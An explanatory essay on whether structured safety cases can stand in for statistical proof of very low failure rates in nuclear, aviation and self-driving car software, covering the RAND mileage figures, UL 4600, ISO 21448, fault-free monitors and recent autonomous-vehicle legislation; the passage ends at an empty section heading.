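# Whether argument-based safety cases escape the statistical burden of proving low failure rates

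## Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates, and what a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power stations, aircraft, railways and military equipment, and more recently for self-driving cars and the most capable AI models. People accept such systems only if they almost never cause serious harm, which is hard to establish by testing. A company may need centuries of testing to learn how often its self-driving car kills someone, though it can learn within weeks how often the car brakes too late.

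Some engineers therefore hope a safety case can show that a system's failure rate is very low, which testing cannot do. Others reply that a claim about a failure rate has to rest on observing how often the system fails, however good the argument around it. Readers need a little arithmetic and a fairly concrete picture of what a safety case contains to follow this dispute.

### Exposure, failure rate and probability of failure on demand

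Exposure is the amount of real or representative operation observed, such as miles for a car, flight hours for an aircraft or queries for a chatbot. A failure rate is the expected number of harmful failures per unit of exposure. This measure suits machines that work continuously. A reactor protection system is on standby most of the time, and an hour on standby reveals very little about it, so engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails the next time the plant needs it. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) defines a demand for this setting as a set of sensor readings that requires the system to shut the reactor down and keep it safe. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives a typical target for each measure. The target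 for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was one failure in 1,000 demands. For aircraft flight control, it can be one failure in a billion flight hours.

A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) explain in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that software failure is still a matter of probability, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make the program fail or when those inputs will turn up in use. A failure rate therefore describes a program in a particular environment. Littlewood warns that engineers cannot test software in one environment and then calculate how reliable it will be in another. For example, they could not calculate how reliable a car's software will be on city streets from miles driven on quiet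 motorways.

### What a clean record proves

A run without failures never shows that the failure rate is zero. It does count against rates so high that a failure would probably have turned up by now. If a system fails with probability p on each unit of exposure, independently of every other unit, then it gets through n units without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

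(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean demands, in other words, the bound is about one failure in 1,000. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. He took published series of appendix and gall bladder removals in which no patient died or lost a limb because of a blood vessel injury, and calculated an upper bound on the rate of such injuries for each. The bound was 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest.

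*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "95%" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting its target. To calculate that probability, an assessor must also state how likely the various failure rates seemed before the test began, as Bayesian methods require.

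Modest targets require a manageable number of tests. Littlewood and Wright calculate that 4,603 demands without a failure would give 99% confidence in Sizewell B's target of one failure in 1,000, and the operator had a simulator that could produce thousands of realistic demands. A single failure would have raised the total to 6,636, even if everyone had agreed not to repair the fault. In practice a regulator will insist on a repair. Littlewood and Wright object to giving the repaired program the same test again, because any system, however bad, will eventually pass if it repeats the test often enough.

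Showing that a flight control system fails no more than once in a billion hours requires about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take a single aircraft flying nonstop about 340,000 years.

### The RAND calculation

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, uses the death rate for American drivers in 2013 as its benchmark, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, then 55 vehicles, drove roughly 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009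 and 2015.

The 275 million miles are a minimum. By design, a car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and even a car ten times safer would fail it about one time in four. Since real cars will eventually have fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. That precision requires observing about 96 deaths (the square of 1.96/0.2), which at the human rate would take some 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the 100 cars.

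Comparing two rates is even harder. To show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, a developer would need about 11 billion miles. If the car were only 5% safer, the developer would need 215 billion miles, which would take the same fleet nearly 10,000 years. The difficulty comes from how rare deaths are, and it would arise with any rare event. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock estimate that matching the human injury rate would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving for the fleet.

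The 400-year figure assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, called the figure "just silly" and proposed 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, which would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and the same fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But putting 100,000 cars into daily use amounts to releasing the product. If they were as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die over the 8.8 billion miles. A large fleet can settle the question for a regulator who is willing to wait until after release, but it is much less useful to one who has to decide beforehand, which was the decision Kalra and Paddock had in mind.

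All these figures rest on assumptions that favour the developer. Zhao and colleagues spell them out: the chance of a failure is the same in every mile, what happens in one mile does not affect any other, the vehicle is a finished version, and its driving conditions stay the same. The miles must also represent the driving the claim covers. Bishop and colleagues add, for tests in general, that whoever judges the results must recognise every failure and raise no false alarms.

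Self-driving cars break several of these conditions. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the RAND report dated and points out that each software update, perhaps every week, may invalidate the experience gathered before it, as may each change in where the cars drive. He also doubts that anyone can precisely define the human benchmark, which varies with many factors and which companies have a motive to choose in their own favour. Kalra and Paddock had recognised part of this problem, noting that the American death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

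These objections make the mileage figures less trustworthy, but they do little to show that driving can prove safety. If an update invalidates part of the driving record, the developer has less evidence than the formula assumes. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones was answering, defended the calculation roughly on the grounds that it helps to know, before taking the claim seriously, that the evidence falls far short even in the best conditions, when nothing changes. He and Bev Littlewood had made the same argument about commercial aviation in 1993.

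Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. They wanted to supplement it with other methods, such as simulation, scenario testing and pilot schemes, but warned that even all of these together might not establish safety before release. They did not discuss how to combine such different kinds of evidence, and a safety case is roughly a proposal for doing so.

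### What a safety case contains

The official British definition of a safety case comes from a defence standard, and the Ministry of Defence repeats it in its guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and must concern a given application in a given environment. Almost any kind of evidence may support it, such as test results, historical records, analysis or expert judgement.

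*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, for instance a limit on the yearly probability of a disaster. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. Usually the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides whether the system may go ahead. Everyone is supposed to assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

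Buhl and colleagues also stress that the top claim of a safety case is about an outcome. The developer has to explain why following the design rules, or passing tests that use the best available methods, makes the system safe enough, not just show that it did so. Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to think about the safety of their own plant as a whole.

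*Safety Case Notations*, a 2008 NASA working paper by Holloway, gives a short example about an imaginary control system with three known hazards. It runs roughly as follows.

- Top claim: the control system is acceptably safe.
  - Sub-claim 1: the developers have eliminated every identified hazard or made it rare enough.
    - Hazard 1 cannot occur. Evidence: formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design.
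    - Hazard 2, which would be catastrophic, has a yearly probability below one in a million. Evidence: fault tree analysis.
    - Hazard 3, which would be serious, has a yearly probability below one in a thousand. Evidence: fault tree analysis.
  - Sub-claim 2: the developers built the software with the degree of care that these hazards call for.
    - The main protection system meets integrity level 4, and the back-up meets level 2. Evidence: records of how the developers worked.

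The argument is what connects one line to the line above it. Here it consists of comparing each hazard with the limit for its severity and claiming that the software work was careful enough. Holloway regards argument and evidence as equally necessary, because an argument without evidence should convince nobody and evidence without an argument is unexplained. He also notes that safety arguments are rarely, if ever, deductive. Unlike a proof in geometry, they establish their conclusion only to some level of confidence.

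By the rule of three, an engineer who wanted to show the one-in-a-million figure for hazard 2 from a clean record would need three million years of operation. Nobody has such a record, so the figure comes from a fault tree analysis. The engineer starts from the accident, works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and combines their probabilities. If an accident needs two independent parts to fail in the same year, and each does so with a probability of one in a thousand, the probability of the accident is one in a million. Thousands of years of record for each part are much easier to get than millions for the whole system, since a manufacturer may have thousands of copies of the part in service.

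This does reduce the testing needed, but the argument now depends on other claims. The two parts must fail independently, the tree must contain every route to the accident, and the list of three hazards must be complete. Sub-claim 2 has a different weakness, which is that it contains no failure rate. Bishop and colleagues observe that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics and software, ties its integrity levels to failure probabilities and requires more evidence at the higher levels, but contains no guidance on how confident anyone may be that a system has reached its target level.

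Bishop and colleagues describe how a safety case and statistical testing were both used for Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence, which included the quality of the production process and close analysis of the code, was strong enough to support that figure. Engineers then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the simpler hardware system that backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure on qualitative evidence and licensed the reactor. A long series of realistic test demands supported that figure with high confidence only after the reactor was licensed.

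That history might suggest that a good argument can stand in for the missing exposure, since the regulators made their judgement before the tests supported it. But the target was modest enough for a test to check, and part of the burden had moved to a second system that needed its own justification. For self-driving cars, the gap between the target and what testing can show is far wider, and closing it by mileage is impractical. Two standards address this problem. UL 4600 covers the safety cases of autonomous products, and ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns cars that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

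A developer who cannot collect the exposure needed to prove a very low failure rate might present a safety case instead. The case might supply the missing proof by combining evidence that is strong enough together, though no part is strong enough alone. It might prove something different but still useful, such as that the developer looked hard for hazards and dealt with each one it found. Or it might only replace one burden of proof with another, so that instead of asking for 275 million miles, a reviewer must ask how anyone knows that the list of hazards is complete and the argument is sound.

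## The view that a structured argument can replace the missing miles

Some engineers think that developers who try to prove safety by counting miles misunderstand what makes a system safe. The best known is Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, UL 4600's main author. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) objects that people keep arguing for safety by "brute force testing", although testing alone does not create safe software. He wants them to argue from safety engineering instead, which means working out what could go wrong, judging how serious each danger is, reducing it, checking the result, and learning from the product in service.

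Koopman also denies that a low average failure rate would make a car acceptable. A fleet could kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still drive negligently, or put most of the risk on one district's residents. He points out that 11 of the San Francisco Fire Department's 74 robotaxi incidents happened in the Tenderloin, a poor part of the city. He therefore calls a system acceptable when a safety case shows that it meets a set of constraints covering such things as total risk, who bears that risk, negligence and the law. If he is right, crash statistics from several billion miles would still leave much of the safety case unsupported. But the constraints normally include a limit on total risk, and adding others does not make that limit easier to meet.

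Surprises are another reason to prefer engineering to more test miles. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told the US Congress that the AI in self-driving cars is good at what it has been taught and "bad at surprises". Robotaxis had driven over pressurized fire hoses, dragged fallen power lines down a street and run into a stopped bus. A test fleet may drive for years before it meets a fallen power line, but an engineer who has thought of that hazard can test for it right away by laying a cable across a track.

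### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published the first edition in 2020, and the third edition extended it to lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard contains no driving test and doesn't require particular sensors. "We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

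A developer who follows UL 4600 has to analyse the hazards, show that its engineers worked with enough rigour, and define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive. The safety case must also explain what the vehicle does when those conditions no longer hold, such as when fog comes down mid-journey. Most of the first edition's 281 pages consist of prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended, about things developers might overlook. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and a strip of black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. Developers may set aside any prompts that do not matter for their vehicle.

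UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard, gives the example of a sensor covered in mud. The safety case would describe how the perception, braking and fallback systems respond, what timing the engineers assumed, which tests, simulations or field data support the response, and how much risk remains. A case for a whole fleet would answer thousands of such questions. The publisher sells the standard, so it has an incentive to praise it. But the example shows why a long list of prompts might replace many miles of driving, since a new company can use the list to learn from other people's accidents.

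UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the case after release. They attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to particular claims. If the case relies on the car rarely losing track of a cyclist, the company counts how often this happens on the road and must revisit the argument if the count is too high. Tracking failures are much more common than deaths, so the company can discover a false assumption long before it shows up in the death rate.

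Finally, the developer audits itself and an independent assessor reviews the case. The assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to use an outside firm. A company that passes receives no certificate and does not have to tell anyone that it complies. This is rather weak protection for the public, who have to rely on the quality of an argument they may never see.

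Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "acceptably safe" means that the loss rate is acceptably low, so he does not claim that the standard removes the need for a low failure rate. His method is supposed to give good reasons for believing that the rate is low before anyone has driven the miles needed to measure it.

### How ISO 21448 searches for hazards

A hazard analysis is only as good as the search for hazards behind it. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, sets out how to search for SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) hazards, which can arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera with nothing broken in it may fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. An older car standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Koopman asked Congress to make carmakers follow both standards, along with UL 4600.

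ISO 21448 divides all the scenarios a car might meet into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car handles it, and the developer has checked | Area 2: the developer knows that the car may behave dangerously |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: the car would handle it, but nobody has looked | Area 3: the car may behave dangerously, and nobody has noticed |

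The developer tries to make both hazardous areas small enough. Redesigning the car to cope with a known danger moves that scenario from area 2 to area 1. The developer has to discover a scenario in area 3 before fixing it, so progress there mostly means moving scenarios into area 2.

The developer of a car that brakes automatically for obstacles first specifies what the braking function should do and where, and then asks how it could cause harm. For example, the car might brake hard on a motorway for no reason, and the car behind might run into it. The developer then sets an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk of this kind is tolerable.

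The engineers next look for weaknesses in the design and for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a weakness leads to dangerous behaviour. For example, a radar that judges height badly is harmless on an open road, but the car may mistake a steel bridge overhead for a stationary lorry and brake hard. Engineers find such conditions by studying the limits of each sensor, reading accident reports and going through the operational design domain piece by piece. They might then require the camera to confirm what the radar detects, or limit how hard the car can brake on radar data alone.

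The team first tests the known scenarios deliberately, driving under many bridges in different weather. It then looks for unknown scenarios with long drives on ordinary roads, randomised simulations and other methods that may reveal them. After that the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and if it releases the car, it keeps watching for new triggering conditions. There is a separate dispute about how anyone could estimate the size of the unknown hazardous area.

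The standard asks for numbers at two points. An acceptance criterion may be qualitative, but it is often a rate, such as a maximum number of injuries per hour of driving. The developer then needs validation targets, which say how much evidence will show that the car meets the criterion. ISO 21448 fixes no universal figure for either. It does include worked examples of how to get from one to the other, using a relation of this kind:

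rate of harm = rate of dangerous behaviour × chance that someone is in danger × chance that nobody avoids the crash × chance that the crash causes the harm

Suppose a developer will tolerate one injury from needless braking in 100 million hours. In this example, another car is close behind in one needless stop out of ten, its driver fails to stop in time in a tenth of those cases, and a tenth of the resulting crashes injure somebody. One needless stop in 1,000 then causes an injury, so the car may brake needlessly once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, the developer needs 300,000 hours without a needless stop, which 100 cars driving day and night could complete in about four months. If the developer counted injuries directly, it would need 300 million hours without such an injury, which would take the same fleet more than 340 years.

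This is probably the best practical reason to prefer a structured argument to mileage alone, since the same drive now supports a claim a thousand times stronger. The gain depends on the three conditional probabilities, which the developer needs traffic and crash data to estimate, and it covers only one hazard. With ISO 21448, the developer needs fewer miles to support a given claim but still has to drive some.

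### Arguing that a component has no faults

A more radical argument avoids the failure rate, at least for some components. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, distinguish the probability that a program fails on its next use from the probability that it contains no faults, which they call the probability of perfection. A program without faults will not fail, however often it is used, so evidence that it has none applies to any length of service.

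Let p be the probability of perfection, and θ the probability that the program fails on each use if it is faulty. Then

P(no failure in T uses) = p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)ᵀ

As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but p does not change, so the chance of surviving any period of service, however long, is at least p. An engineer who relies on the failure rate alone has to set p to zero, and the chance of survival then falls steadily with use.

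Bertolino and Strigini worked out how much this matters for three systems. Their results give the probability that a component never fails in any copy sold during the product's service life.

| System | Total uses | Failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | Failure rate of 1 in 10 million | Failure rate of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system, 30 years | 60 | 0.94 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
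| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | about 0 | 0.70 | 0.996 |
| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 0.05 |

Engineers can demonstrate a good enough failure rate for the reactor by testing. For the car, even a rate of one failure in a billion trips leaves a 95% chance that the component fails somewhere in the fleet. A 90% probability that the component never fails would guarantee at least a 90% chance of no failure in every case. Aviation rules use similar reasoning, because they require that catastrophic equipment failures not be expected during the entire life of an aircraft type.

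It also fits how engineers think. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, people who approve life-critical software see one more round of checking as a way to make it more likely that the program has no dangerous faults, rather than as a way to lower an upper bound on its failure rate. Code inspections and mathematical proofs support a claim that the program has no dangerous faults more naturally than they support a failure rate of one in a billion.

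Few programs qualify. Bertolino and Strigini could imagine a probability of perfection above 90% in two situations. The program might be extremely simple, such as a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold. Or the claim might cover only certain dangerous failures, which engineers understand completely and have excluded by proof or equally rigorous checks. Harmless faults do not count against a claim about safety. The program must still do what its users need, so a proof that it matches its specification does not help if the specification is wrong.

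The claim that a program is perfect also needs statistical evidence. To estimate the probability of perfection, Bertolino and Strigini would ask how many similar programs the company had produced and how many of those turned out to have no faults. By the rule of three, about 30 comparable programs, all fault-free, would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten such programs is faulty. That number is far smaller than the number of miles a road test would need. But companies rarely have 30 programs that are really alike, and Bertolino and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting the figures.

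They also wanted to keep some testing, because a 99% probability that a program is perfect doesn't limit how badly it could behave if it isn't. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

### A small monitor beside a large model

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to use a component that is probably but not certainly free of faults. Their 2012 paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…*, considers a system with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complicated and presumably has faults. Channel B is so simple, and its engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have no faults.

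Engineers usually cannot multiply the failure rates of two channels, because the demands that defeat one may be just the demands that defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby multiply something else. If B is perfect, the system is safe whatever A does. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A fails. The system can then fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault was settled when its engineers finished it, and does not change from one demand to the next. Given the two probabilities, therefore,

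P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000. About 3,000 demands without a failure would support the figure for A, while testing the whole system directly would take 300,000.

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may have a common source, such as the possibility that the engineers of both channels worked from the same mistaken requirement. To account for this, Littlewood and Rushby in effect add to the product the probability of a shared mistake that defeats both channels. If that probability is one in 10,000, it is ten times the product in the example and accounts for nearly all the risk. A very good second channel therefore greatly reduces the total risk only if the two teams have very little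 in common.

Littlewood and Rushby extended the analysis to monitors, which watch another component and step in when it does something dangerous. This design is attractive for a self-driving car, where a learned model drives and a small program checks each planned movement against simple rules about speed and distance, braking if the plan breaks them. The argument for perfection then has to cover only the small program. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) developed safety case templates for this kind of design in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl. Their monitor has separate guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour.

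The driving model could hardly be perfect. A training process, rather than an engineer, set its millions or billions of numerical parameters. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so there is no complete specification to prove the model against. Developers already know that such models make mistakes, so the probability that this one is perfect is roughly zero, and the only sensible claim to make about it is a failure rate.

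A monitor on a car faces problems that one in a reactor does not. It must detect pedestrians, and if it relies on the same neural network as the driving model, one missed detection makes both fail. Separate radar or lidar helps but makes the monitor more complex. Stopping can also be dangerous. A needless reactor shutdown mostly costs money, but a needless emergency stop on a motorway can kill someone, so the developer must show that the monitor rarely intervenes when it should not. The argument is strongest where a few measurements define the danger and the safe response is obvious.

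### When the argument is good enough

A developer who gives up mileage as the measure of success needs another way to decide when to stop. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) proposes that a safety case should be indefeasible, meaning that the people who wrote it have considered objections so thoroughly that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision" to put the system into service. Small doubts may remain if they would not change the conclusion.

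Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is stricter than ordinary practice. They want every step above the evidence to be deductive, so that each claim follows logically from the ones below it. They discuss a teaching example in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument concludes that he is because he meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. This conclusion follows only if those four points cover everything important. Under Assurance 2.0, the writer of the argument would have to claim explicitly that they do and support that claim separately, for instance with statistics on how safely young men drive.

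A test result only makes a claim more likely, so evidence cannot be deductive in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether the evidence is strong enough to pass a threshold. If it is, they treat the claim as established in the rest of the argument. The developers also search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. They record any doubts they cannot remove and estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it could do. For instance, if a spacecraft can tolerate two faults on a mission, its developers would have to consider the chance of a third.

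This standard is appealing because a reviewer can apply it on the day the system is finished, with no record of operation. It also directs the reviewer's effort to the weakest parts of the argument, which a mileage total cannot do. But indefeasibility is a judgement about the argument, and a reviewer cannot derive a failure rate from it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe ways to calculate a probability for the top claim, but recommend them mainly for less critical systems and for weighing the remaining doubts. Someone also has to decide which doubts are credible, and cannot consider doubts that nobody has thought of.

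Bloomfield and Rushby are cautious about machine learning. They think a safety case can only set out reasons why a system is safe, and those reasons must already exist in its design. Developers who write the case after building the system have to discover the reasons, which may be impossible for a learned system that lacks the necessary structure. The strictest version of the argument-based view therefore fits a driving model poorly, and again better suits the simpler components around the model.

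### How far the law has adopted safety cases

Lawmakers have been less hesitant, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance after release. The vehicle must also drive at least as well as a competent human. According to a GlobalAutoRegs report on the forum's March session, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with a pass mark. The United States voted for the rules, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) notes that they have no force there until the national road safety regulator, NHTSA, writes its own.

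California requires a company to both prepare a structured safety case and complete 50,000 test miles in each phase of testing, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department reviews the case and may consult outside experts, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure show only that failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, whereas American drivers cover some 92 million miles for every death. The required miles can therefore expose a car that fails often, but any claim about deaths has to come from the rest of the safety case.

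The most ambitious American proposal is in the BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport funding bill that would direct the Department of Transportation to write a safety standard for automated commercial lorries and buses within two years. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) explains that each manufacturer would have to present a safety case to support its conclusion that the vehicle offers "an equivalent or greater level of safety" than a human-driven one. The case would describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the engineering methods and the cybersecurity plan. Marc Scribner, a transport analyst at the Reason Foundation, defended the approach in the foundation's magazine, Reason (2026), arguing that nobody yet agrees on a suitable performance standard or on how to test for one.

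The bill would let manufacturers certify themselves, and Sidley notes that it is unclear how regulators would judge whether a safety case is adequate. Koopman's approach relies heavily on independent assessment, so a self-certified case would lose one of its main protections. The bill's sponsors do not seem to trust the argument everywhere, since they would require a human operator on board school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials even after the manufacturer had argued that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A separate proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would extend self-certified safety cases to robotaxis and other automated cars, as Smart Cities Dive reported when a House committee considered the draft in January 2026.

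Neither bill is law. The title of *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) is premature, since only the House transport committee had approved the BUILD America 250 Act, by 62 votes to 2 in May. Congress has since extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, reported in November that the full House had never debated the bill and was unlikely to before the new Congress meets in January. Rick Larsen, the Democrat who expects to lead the committee then, wants to use it as the starting point for a new bill.

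## The view that every failure-rate claim still rests on exposure data

A manufacturer that certifies its own lorry as at least as safe as a human-driven one is making a claim about a failure rate, even if the law doesn't require a number. Since the early 1990s, a group of reliability researchers, most of them at City, University of London, have argued that nobody can support such a claim without exposure data, meaning records of how often the system, its parts or similar systems have failed. They agree that good engineering makes systems safer, but doubt that anyone can tell how much safer from the engineering alone.

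### Where each kind of evidence runs out

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how strong a claim each kind of evidence that engineers offer for critical software could support. Their main example was the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The size of aircraft fleets makes such a strict target more reasonable. If one system on each of 1,000 aircraft just met it, there would still be about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

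They began with testing. Suppose an observer has no opinion about the failure rate and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their Bayesian calculation, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This is one half when t equals t₀, so even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours without failure. An observer who starts with an opinion faces the same problem. In another of their examples, the target is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, but the test lasts only 1,000 hours. For one observer to believe after the test that the system meets the target, that observer must have given it a 46% chance beforehand, so the test raised the estimate by four percentage points.

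Developers can also extrapolate from the failures they find and fix. Littlewood and Strigini show that this has diminishing returns, using data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, leaving many rare ones. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have appeared only once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, which would not be reflected in data from before the repair. Littlewood therefore thinks the cautious course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last repair.

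Evidence about the development process has a similar limit. If a method has produced n systems, all of which met the target, and the next project is just like the others, an observer who began with no opinion should expect it to succeed with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes give 92% and fifty give 98%. Even these figures are generous, because no one has a measure of how similar two projects are. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether, and how closely, building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands. Few companies could determine n either, since they would first need to show that each earlier system had met its target.

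Two redundant channels often fail on the same demands, a weakness that Littlewood and Rushby had to work around. In experiments with separately written versions of a program, two versions were more reliable than one, but by much less than independence would imply. To measure the improvement in a given case, engineers have to count the joint failures, which is the original testing problem again. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) concluded in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of an official British study group, that claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence between software systems "are not believable".

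A mathematical proof does not help if the specification is wrong. Mechanical engineers handle the same problem by adding a margin, which works because a bridge that has carried 100 tonnes will carry 50. Software usually lacks this continuity, so a program that copes with 100 aircraft on a radar screen may fail at 64.

Safety cases combine these kinds of evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini agreed that the combination supports a stronger claim than any one kind alone. A good development process justifies more confidence before testing, and successful tests then increase it. But if the initial confidence is fairly weak, a feasible amount of testing still leaves the failure rate that the evidence supports several orders of magnitude above the rate required.

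Extra favourable evidence can even reduce confidence, so a safety case writer cannot assume that it always strengthens the claim. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) describes a model of an assessor who is 99.6% confident that a system meets its target, but only 67% confident after seeing more than 17,000 test cases without a failure. The failure-free record might mean that the system is very reliable, but it might also mean that the mechanism for judging the test results is broken and misses failures. With certain starting beliefs, an assessor who adds a second line of argument, such as formal verification, may lose confidence in the same way. Littlewood was not sure how often this happens in practice, and other plausible starting beliefs gave a respectable gain in confidence.

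Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that "no solution exists, at present" for validating such extreme targets in complex software. Even developers who had built a system that met such a target would not know it until after very extensive use. Littlewood and Strigini blamed a shortage of evidence, so they did not expect better statistical methods to help much.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by this conclusion but complained that readers kept crediting them with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, that they had never set. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence its developers can collect, and cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible since 1993. In such tests, the main constraint becomes doubt about the simulator. They also wanted engineers to record how often "proved" properties turn out to be false,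 which nobody was doing. Their position is compatible with much of what Koopman recommends, because they would accept evidence of careful engineering as support for a number once somebody had measured how well such engineering works.

### A modest target at Sizewell B

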